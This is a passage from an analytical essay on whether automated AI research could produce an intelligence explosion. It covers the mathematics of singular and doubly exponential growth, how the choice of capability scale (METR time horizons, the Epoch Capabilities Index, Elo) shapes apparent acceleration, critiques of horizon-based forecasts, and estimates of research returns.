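Ord's main example of something in between is f(A) = A log A. Since log 1 is zero, this model could never leave a starting level of 1, but a slight change fixes that without affecting its long-run behaviour:

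dA/dt = 0.5 × A × (1 + log A)

Growth again starts at 50% a year, and the rate rises forever. Successive tenfold gains take 2.39, 1.06, 0.69, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.34 years. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, like the sum of doubling times of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. A therefore stays finite at any given time. It grows doubly exponentially, which means that its logarithm grows roughly exponentially.

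Although this model is not singular, it reaches a thousandfold gain in 4.1 years, compared with 4.7 for the singular model with p = 1.4, and it stays ahead until both have grown nearly 50,000-fold. At year 5, when the singular model diverges, A has grown about 72,000-fold in this model. Whether growth is singular depends on how f behaves at extremely high levels of A, which may have little to do with how much A changes in the years people care about.

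Kurzweil's n log n has this form. In his 2003 exchange with Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he preferred it to n raised to a power above 1, partly because he thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data.

His doubt that information could be infinite only slightly favours A log A over A^1.4. With A log A, in the example above, A grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, in nine and a half years, which is also impossible in a finite world. If the objection counts against A^1.4 as a description of the whole path, it also counts against A log A, but a few years later.

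Ord gives a better reason to take the form seriously. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution rises with log A because they benefit slightly from each other's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Economists might reply that this requires a further coincidence, since even exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. Ord answers that it only looks so unlikely to someone who has already assumed a power law and is asking which power. Still, he concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and f could easily fall outside it if researchers also duplicate each other's work or ideas get harder to find. For an equation without delays, A log A is possible, but there is no strong reason to expect it.

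### What a finite stretch of data can show

The test depends on how f behaves as A goes to infinity, so measurements of progress between two levels of A can't settle it. Suppose someone measures f perfectly while A grows a thousandfold and finds that it is exactly 0.5A^1.4. If f keeps following this formula, A diverges about four months later. If f is instead proportional to A from then on, A grows at a constant rate of about 790% a year and never diverges.

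Low returns can be misleading in the same way. Suppose that p is 0.8 for the first thousandfold gain, which takes 30 years, and then rises to 1.4. The growth rate falls during those 30 years, and researchers might reasonably conclude that no explosion is coming, but A diverges about 20 years after p rises.

Researchers could look for a trend in the elasticity of f, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1%. In a power law, the elasticity is always p. In the A log A example, it starts at 2 and falls to 1.30 after a tenfold gain in A and 1.13 after a thousandfold gain. It is above 1 at every level, yet A never diverges. If the bracket in that equation is squared, A diverges after two years, although the elasticity again falls towards 1. After a millionfold gain, the elasticity is 1.07 in the original model and 1.13 in the squared one, so researchers could hardly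 tell the two apart if their estimate had an error of 0.1.

Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for singular growth and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against it. Neither is decisive without strong assumptions about the form of f. This seems right, and it matters much more for the strong sense of "explosion" than for the others. One can find out whether progress is several times as fast as before, or whether its growth rate has risen over the past two years, without knowing how f behaves at infinity.

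In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed handling this uncertainty by writing down a range of possible growth curves, discarding those that history rules out and making predictions from the rest, instead of fitting a single best curve. He warned that the range should be wide enough to include the true path. A range that contains only power laws fails that standard, since it leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but does not diverge in finite time.

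### The divergence as a sign that the model has failed

Something the equation leaves out must limit progress before the date at which the solution diverges, so that date is not a forecast. Ord compares this with physics, where researchers often treat a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model breaks down.

What takes over can be negligible for most of the path. Suppose capability can't go above 1,000 and the p = 1.4 model becomes

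dA/dt = 0.5 × A^1.4 × (1 − A/1000)

This model reaches a hundredfold gain after 4.26 years, compared with 4.21 without the limit. At year 5, when A becomes infinite in the original model, it is only about 840 in this one. The original equation is therefore reliable up to the first hundredfold gain but useless for the last few months before year 5.

The useful forecasts are therefore those for the period before the divergence, such as the prediction that the first tenfold gain takes three years and the step from a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain takes six months. The date of divergence is also sensitive to p. With k still at 0.5, the divergence comes after 6.7 years if p is 1.3 and after 4 years if p is 1.5, compared with 5 years in the original case.

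In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said that he applies the word "singularity" to human history as a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, not to mean a point of infinity. Densities there are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past the horizon from outside. On this reading, the date of a singularity is when prediction becomes difficult, which does not require any integral to be finite.

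### Physical limits and proposed tests

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the integral test into something that companies and regulators could use. They replace f(A) with an upper bound:

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × S

S is the most that the hardware can contribute to progress, and Φ(A) describes how the effect of that contribution changes with the level of capability. S is the smallest of three limits. The first is set by how fast data can move in and out of the system, the second by how fast it can move in and out of memory, and the third by Landauer's principle, which gives a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre using a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Converting bits into progress also requires a value for the maximum gain in capability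 per bit processed, which the paper does not estimate.

If S can't exceed some fixed value and the integral of 1/Φ(A) is infinite, A can't diverge in finite time. This follows from the same reasoning as Ord's test, and it is useful because it requires only an upper bound on f, not its exact form.

The physical limits constrain growth less than the paper's summary suggests. If Φ(A) is proportional to A^1.4, a cap on power limits only k. Halving S halves k, which moves the divergence from 5 years to 10. Preventing divergence with a power cap alone would require lowering the cap to about 40% of its previous level with each tenfold gain in capability. Whether growth diverges therefore depends on the shape of Φ, which the laws of thermodynamics do not determine. Φ includes the feedback that people disagree about, because better software gets more out of each bit.

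The rule that p ≤ 1 prevents divergence also requires S to stay bounded, and one of the paper's own case studies omits this condition. In that case study, investment drives computing power to infinity at a finite date, yet Jafari and colleagues conclude that capability does not diverge as long as p ≤ 1. In the counterexample dA/dt = A/(1 − t), p is 1, but the solution A = 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Infinite computing power is unrealistic, but a theorem meant to certify safety should still hold under that assumption.

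To test for singular growth, they propose estimating p from the slope of log(dA/dt) against log A over a moving window of data. A slope significantly above 1 counts as evidence for singular growth. If the slope is not significantly above 1, the measured limits on S hold, and the integral of the estimated 1/Φ is infinite, they say this "certifies" that growth is not singular.

This treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The paper's formula for the amount of data required shows how easily the slope test could fail. Suppose that the true p is 1.1, that the logarithm of A has a standard deviation of 1 across the observations, and that the logarithm of the measured speed has a random error of 0.5. The test then needs about 155 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting that p is above 1 at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 observations, it would miss this more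 than three-quarters of the time. Even a precise estimate would cover only the capability levels observed so far, so extrapolating to infinity would still require an assumption about Φ.

A more basic problem is that the estimated slope depends on the choice of scale. Jafari and colleagues, who claim that it does not, measure capability by how far an AI system's errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen, and they set it to zero at a reference date. Subtracting 1 from A in the model with p = 1.4 also makes the scale start at zero. The slope on the new scale is 0.7 when the original A reaches 2, and it stays below 1 for about the first two years. During that time, the slope would wrongly suggest no divergence in a model that diverges at year 5.

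Their scale also has a maximum, so measured capability can't go to infinity, however capable AI systems become. The scale measures the fall in errors relative to the lowest error rate that any system could achieve, and a system that reaches that rate on every benchmark has the highest possible score.

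## Measures of capability, and whether the record shows acceleration

The slope test that Jafari and colleagues proposed can give different answers on different scales of capability. Whether a graph of AI progress shows acceleration can also depend on the scale.

Chess ratings are the simplest example. In the Elo system, a player's odds of winning depend only on the gap between the two ratings, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program rated 2,000 gains 50 points a year. Its rating grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls each year. But its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years, so on that scale progress is exponential. As Ord says, it is unclear which description is better, because both describe the same games.

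Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that general AI capability has no scale that can show whether progress is accelerating. Comparing the sizes of two advances requires a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Measuring doublings or exponential growth also requires a true zero. The Celsius scale has equal units but no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Winning odds have equal units and a true zero, at which a player always loses.

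The odds that one competitor beats another don't show how much better it is. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer whose tests can detect differences of 1% will almost always pick Alice, while one whose tests can only detect differences of 50% will pick Bob nearly as often. Alice's "job Elo" is far above Bob's with the first employer and close to it with the second, even though the difference in productivity is the same. Likewise, a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

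### The same models on two scales

The best-known graph of AI progress shows the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. For most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

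P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

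The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, much as an IQ score combines many tests. Its equation has nearly the same form as METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. Epoch estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, though many of the scores are missing. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that the same model scores 150.

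The next table compares two OpenAI models on both measures. The horizons come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predates a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 24.2 points |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold |
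| Horizon in doublings from one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 doublings |

On a graph, the ECI rises steadily while the horizon curves sharply upwards. But the horizon also rises at a nearly steady rate when counted in doublings, with one doubling for roughly every four ECI points. Lewis concludes that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. He also finds that the horizon doubles with about every six-percentage-point increase in a model's raw score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the number of tasks solved appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

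The latest values are much higher. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name an ECI of 167. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the company's later Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

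If the horizon is taken as a direct measure of capability, the update to Claude Opus 4.6 would, oddly, be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to the previous version. It raised the horizon from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, which corresponds to about eight more successes per hundred tasks at Lewis's rate.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people more than from AI. Studies of human test-takers find that the time a person needs grows roughly exponentially with how far the task's difficulty exceeds the person's ability. A model whose ability rises steadily will therefore complete tasks whose human times grow exponentially. Those times also depend on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task"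 takes two hours only for a particular kind of person. Lewis admits that time could instead be the real unit of capability, for people as well as machines. On that reading, a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate has become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics.

The ECI does not settle the matter, because its units depend on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. In chess, the record of upsets was good enough to choose between two such curves. But in Epoch's data, a line made of straight segments fits about as well as the S-shaped curve, with the line explaining 87% of the variation and the curve 86%. Changing the curve would not change the broad trend, but it could change the relative sizes of particular advances.

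### Which kinds of growth survive a change of scale

Of the three senses of "explosion", superexponential growth is the most vulnerable to this problem. In Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. If a second researcher tracks B = log A instead, B grows as 0.05t², so it quadruples between months 1 and 2 but rises only 21% between months 10 and 11. The same progress is therefore superexponential when measured by A but has a falling growth rate when measured by B.

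Even the doubly exponential model, dA/dt = 0.5A(1 + log A), becomes dB/dt = 0.5(1 + B), which is close to ordinary exponential growth.

Ord shows, however, that researchers who disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm will still agree on whether growth is singular. A measure passes every finite level before some date if and only if its logarithm does, because neither can grow without bound while the other stays below a limit. The same holds for any two measures if neither can grow without bound unless the other does.

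This agreement concerns the mathematics at infinity, and it may be of little help in practice. In the p = 1.4 model that diverges after five years, A has grown 100,000-fold when about 18 days remain, but its natural logarithm is only 11.5. When about four hours remain, A has grown ten-billion-fold and the logarithm has just reached 23. Someone who watched only the logarithm would see a fairly unremarkable curve until almost the end.

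The measures also stop agreeing when one has a maximum and the other does not. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and its accuracy rises by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Accuracy | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
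| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure grows by 25% in the first year, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. It follows dA/dt = 0.02A² exactly, which is singular growth with a growth exponent of 2, and it reaches infinity in year 5, even though the only change was that accuracy rose in a straight line until the system stopped making mistakes. Ord compares this with the singularity that early descriptions of black holes placed at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that that singularity came from the choice of coordinates.

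METR's horizon behaves in much the same way. If a task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins the task, a model with 99% reliability per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% this rises to 138 steps, at 99.9% to 693, and at 100% there is no limit. In METR's formula too, an infinite h means a 100% chance of success at every task length.

An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses. That would be remarkable, but Ord points out that the system might still lack skills the tasks do not test, such as continual learning or creativity. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with far less computing power. He adds that the horizon measures duration, so its growth gives little reason to expect rounds of AI research to shorten rapidly.

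This problem already occurs in practice. As models approach a perfect score, whether the estimate is 16 hours or several times that depends on a few tasks, and a flaw in one of them can change it greatly.

### The speed-up of 2024

Both measures show progress speeding up. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, but *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time was shorter still, at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as an increase from about threefold growth a year to tenfold. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

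The two speed-ups match, in that the number of ECI points gained per doubling barely changed. It was 4.6 in the earlier period, at seven months per doubling and about 8 points a year, and 5 in the later period, at four months and 15 points a year. One would expect this if both measures capture the same thing on different scales, so together they are weaker evidence than they appear.

Lewis offers a reason to doubt both. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. The longer tasks may separate models more sharply, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Raising a model's reliability per step from 90% to 95% adds 5 percentage points to its success rate on one-step tasks, but on ten-step tasks it raises the rate from 35% to 60%. If so, steady progress would produce an upward kink when models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds the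 kink at a raw score of about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

One oddity in METR's data fits this explanation. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The fitted curve no longer has to account for failures on easy tasks, so it becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

The ECI may have a similar kink. Its speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new benchmarks favour what the new models are good at, the index will rise faster even when general capability does not. WeirdML, a single benchmark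 that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration.

Lewis rightly calls his case "far from conclusive", since a real speed-up caused by reasoning models would produce most of the same patterns. But his analysis does show that the agreement between METR and Epoch is not the independent confirmation it seems to be.

Even if the speed-up is real, it may not come from AI doing AI research. A forum commenter, matheus popst, argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools began to help researchers at AI companies. He attributes the acceleration to the companies rapidly expanding new and expensive training methods from a very low base, which he says can't continue for long. His date for when the tools became useful rests on anecdotes, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar explanation and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning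 (training by trial and error) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

Growth after 2024 is more informative about an intelligence explosion than the kink itself. If feedback were making growth superexponential on the horizon scale, the ECI would curve upwards. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates that the ECI has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, or 16 a year. This looks like one increase in speed followed by a steady pace, which fits compressed progress, although a doubling of speed is a mild version. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also finds no sign of runaway acceleration, and thinks the self-improvement loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

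Even if the ECI trend is steady, capabilities it doesn't measure could be accelerating. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models' time horizons without chain of thought, the written reasoning they normally produce before an answer. Across 43 benchmarks, this no-CoT horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* later estimated that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, between two and four doublings higher. The estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, and covers only one model. But it would be a clear break from the earlier no-CoT trend, which had been much slower than METR's.

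An alternative is to directly measure something people care about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones, usage and what people are willing to pay. These have clearer units, but they respond slowly to changes in capability and depend on many other things. While the time horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. No one could have predicted these productivity effects from either graph.

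### Horizon curves with a built-in end date

Some forecasters have fitted the horizon with a curve whose doubling time shrinks indefinitely. The best-known example is the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version of the forecast's model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on), infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1, or 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, a date determined by the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction. This is the power-law equation again, with a growth exponent of about 1.15.

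The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 12,288 hours, about six years of full-time work, from three very different starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 42 seconds | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 0.04 seconds | 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

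Starting from a task length a million times shorter adds more than six years to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only one year if each doubling is faster than the last. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, since a forecast supposedly based on how long a task AI systems can do today should depend heavily on that length, and this one barely does. titotal also argued that the forecast gave little justification for assuming that doubling times shrink, and that the resulting curve fitted the historical record poorly.

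Lifland replied that some of the specific criticisms were correct but defended the idea that successive doublings get faster. The main argument for it is that skilled people have no obvious maximum task length. If AI systems match people at tasks of every length by some date, their horizon is infinite on that date, and exponential growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. A related argument is that longer projects may require few additional skills, so someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn little to manage a two-year project. If AI systems acquire the missing skills at a steady rate, later doublings should come faster.

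These arguments are reasonable, but they don't support a figure of 10% or show that the acceleration has begun. They also make the horizon less useful as evidence of an intelligence explosion. If the horizon becomes infinite when AI systems acquire, at a steady rate, the last few skills they need for long tasks, it does so in the same way as the time between failures, and nothing else about the systems has to speed up.

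The record does not settle the question either. METR compared several curves using models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line, but that data ends early in the period of faster growth. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.6 months passes through both points and stays finite at every date. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the latest took 3 months, nearly passes through both points too, because it completes 7.7 doublings in 34 months. That curve becomes infinite 27 months after Claude Opus 4.6, in the spring of 2028.

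How much each doubling time shrinks is just as hard to measure. If the first doubling takes 4 months, five doublings take 20 months at a constant pace, 18.1 months if each is 5% shorter than the one before, and 16.4 months if each is 10% shorter. The last two totals differ by less than two months, but the 5% case diverges after 80 months and the 10% case after 40.

The later AI Futures Model, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and two colleagues, makes the horizon depend on effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips or researchers can delay the doublings. Its forecast date for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's. It still allows each doubling to need less progress than the last, in which case the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The new model is a clear improvement,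 because its end date no longer follows directly from the curve's first two numbers. But the forecast still depends on a horizon far outside the range of METR's tasks. Lewis notes that the forecasters extrapolate the horizon for 80% success to somewhere between 3 and 125 years.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled the forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and observed that the population "remains finite".

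The curve had some basis. A population follows a hyperbola if its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, and growth rates had been rising for centuries. The curve also matched the actual population well for a while. The table compares the approximate world population with a hyperbola that has the same end date and passes through the 3 billion people alive in 1960.

| Year | Hyperbola | World population |
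|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.9 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 145 billion | 8.2 billion |

Thirty years after the forecast, the curve was still within about 4% of the actual population, but its growth rate was already wrong. It required growth of 2.7% a year in 1990, while the population was growing at less than 2%. The actual growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and had been falling since, as people had fewer children. Someone comparing growth rates would have noticed the failure decades before someone comparing only the totals.

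AI progress might not slow for any similar reason. But in this case, a long historical record, a plausible feedback and three decades of accurate predictions were not enough to make the divergence date meaningful. The record of AI time horizons is much shorter, at about seven years.

### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Growth rates are the right measure to watch, but they are noisy. Li and colleagues calculate how much data an observer would need under almost perfect conditions.

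In their model, progress consists of separate improvements, each of which multiplies A, here the quality of AI software, by the same factor. The waiting times between them are random. Under steady exponential growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating growth, the rate is proportional to A raised to the power ε, which equals the growth exponent minus 1. Each improvement then raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a fixed step:

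ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

where h is the size of an improvement. An observer records the first n waiting times and decides once which kind of growth produced them. For small steps, the number needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

The value of z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration.

The exponent comes from how the evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has changed by kℓ. A single waiting time provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that change, so the early waiting times provide almost none. The total evidence over n improvements is proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer needs a fixed total, so n has to grow as ℓ^(−2/3). Halving ℓ requires about 1.6 times as many improvements.

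Suppose each improvement is worth 10% and ε is 0.39, which Li and colleagues take from the central estimates in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Then ℓ = 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The first factor in the formula is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29. The exact minimum is 30, because the error is still 5.4% after 29 improvements.

Thirty improvements of 10% multiply A by 17. If A initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, these thirty improvements take 11.4 months on average. By then, improvements would be arriving three times as fast as at the start, and the model would diverge after another 5.6 months on average. The results depend strongly on the size of the improvements.

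| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average time taken | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the randomness averages out and the observer can detect acceleration with most of the time remaining, but if it comes in a few large steps, the observer detects it almost too late to matter. Nobody has directly measured which case is closer to the truth, and Li and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

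A real observer would face a harder task. The test assumes that the observer knows the starting rate of improvement and exactly how much it would rise with each step. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, or 46 instead of 29. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough. The test also assumes that the acceleration begins with the first observation, whereas a real one could begin at any time. Finally, it assumes that the observer decides only once. Someone who repeated the test after every improvement would raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

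The model also assumes that improvements are independent and equal in size, that none turns out to be a mistake, and that an observer sees each one as it arrives. Outsiders instead see model releases and papers, which can themselves be hard to count. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

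Assuming that improvements are equal in size raises the same problem as chess ratings. To know that two improvements are both worth 10%, the observer needs a scale on which 10% means the same thing at every level. An observer who counts improvements as equal will underestimate the acceleration if later ones are larger, and can find acceleration that isn't there if later ones are smaller. In practice, an observer could also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI systems are doing, and might do better than the formula suggests.

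## Research effort against the rising difficulty of improvement

Li and colleagues set ε, the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1, at 0.39 when they calculated how soon an observer could detect acceleration. This is the difference between how strongly research effort speeds up progress (1.40) and how quickly improvements get harder to find (1.01). Both are parameters in an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth in a whole economy. Most current models of an intelligence explosion use this equation.

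In these models, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. When A doubles, the same result takes half as much computation.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Applied to AI research, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed of progress, and E is research effort. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace but does not affect whether growth accelerates.

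Lambda (λ) measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

Beta (β) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose A doubles while effort stays the same. If β is 0, A's growth rate stays the same. If β is 1, the growth rate halves, so A gains the same absolute amount every year. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

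Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Paul Romer's older growth model is the special case of Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0. In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. But over the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the economic growth rate stayed roughly constant. Jones's equation can explain this because, when β is above zero, a growing workforce may only keep pace with the rising difficulty of improvement.

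Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of computers is fixed. When A doubles, each system needs half as much computing, so the same computers can run twice as many systems. Effort is therefore proportional to A, or E = kA. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here c combines the constants. The result is the familiar power law, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. When β is positive, this is equivalent to the returns ratio, r = λ/β, being above 1.

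Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion and growth is singular. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

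This is the same threshold as in the chip calculation, where doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as much research as the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply it to AI researchers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With λ at 1, r is 1.71 if every doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and 0.63 if it takes three times as much. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the second.

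Progress can be compressed into a short period even when r is 1 or lower. In another of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but A still grows roughly 30-fold in a little under a year.

The step from A to E is safest when A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. Most data instead concern training efficiency, which a company can use to build a more capable system rather than to run more copies. GovAI assumes that effective research labour still rises in proportion to A, and calls this "potentially questionable". The assumption strongly affects how large r must be for growth to accelerate. If doubling A multiplies the effective workforce by only 1.5, r has to exceed 1.71. If it triples the workforce, an r of 0.64 is enough.

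In a related criticism, Ord says that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", because A measures efficiency, and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He considers the model a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

### Estimating the returns ratio from history

No one has observed fully automated AI research, but if the equation also holds for human researchers, their record can reveal r. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

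(dA/dt)/A = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

If this growth rate is steady, E^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Put another way, r is the number of times that A doubles when research effort doubles once.

Forethought gives a simple estimate of r for algorithms in general, not just AI. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of people in US programming jobs rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, which suggests that effort grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

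The formula strictly requires continuously compounded rates, which lower r to 3.6. If effort actually grew by 5% or 9% a year, r would be 5.1 or 2.9. The classes also varied widely around the median, and close to half hardly improved. Eth and Davidson recommend treating this estimate with particular caution.

We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but not their separate values. If λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit the data, so do λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505.

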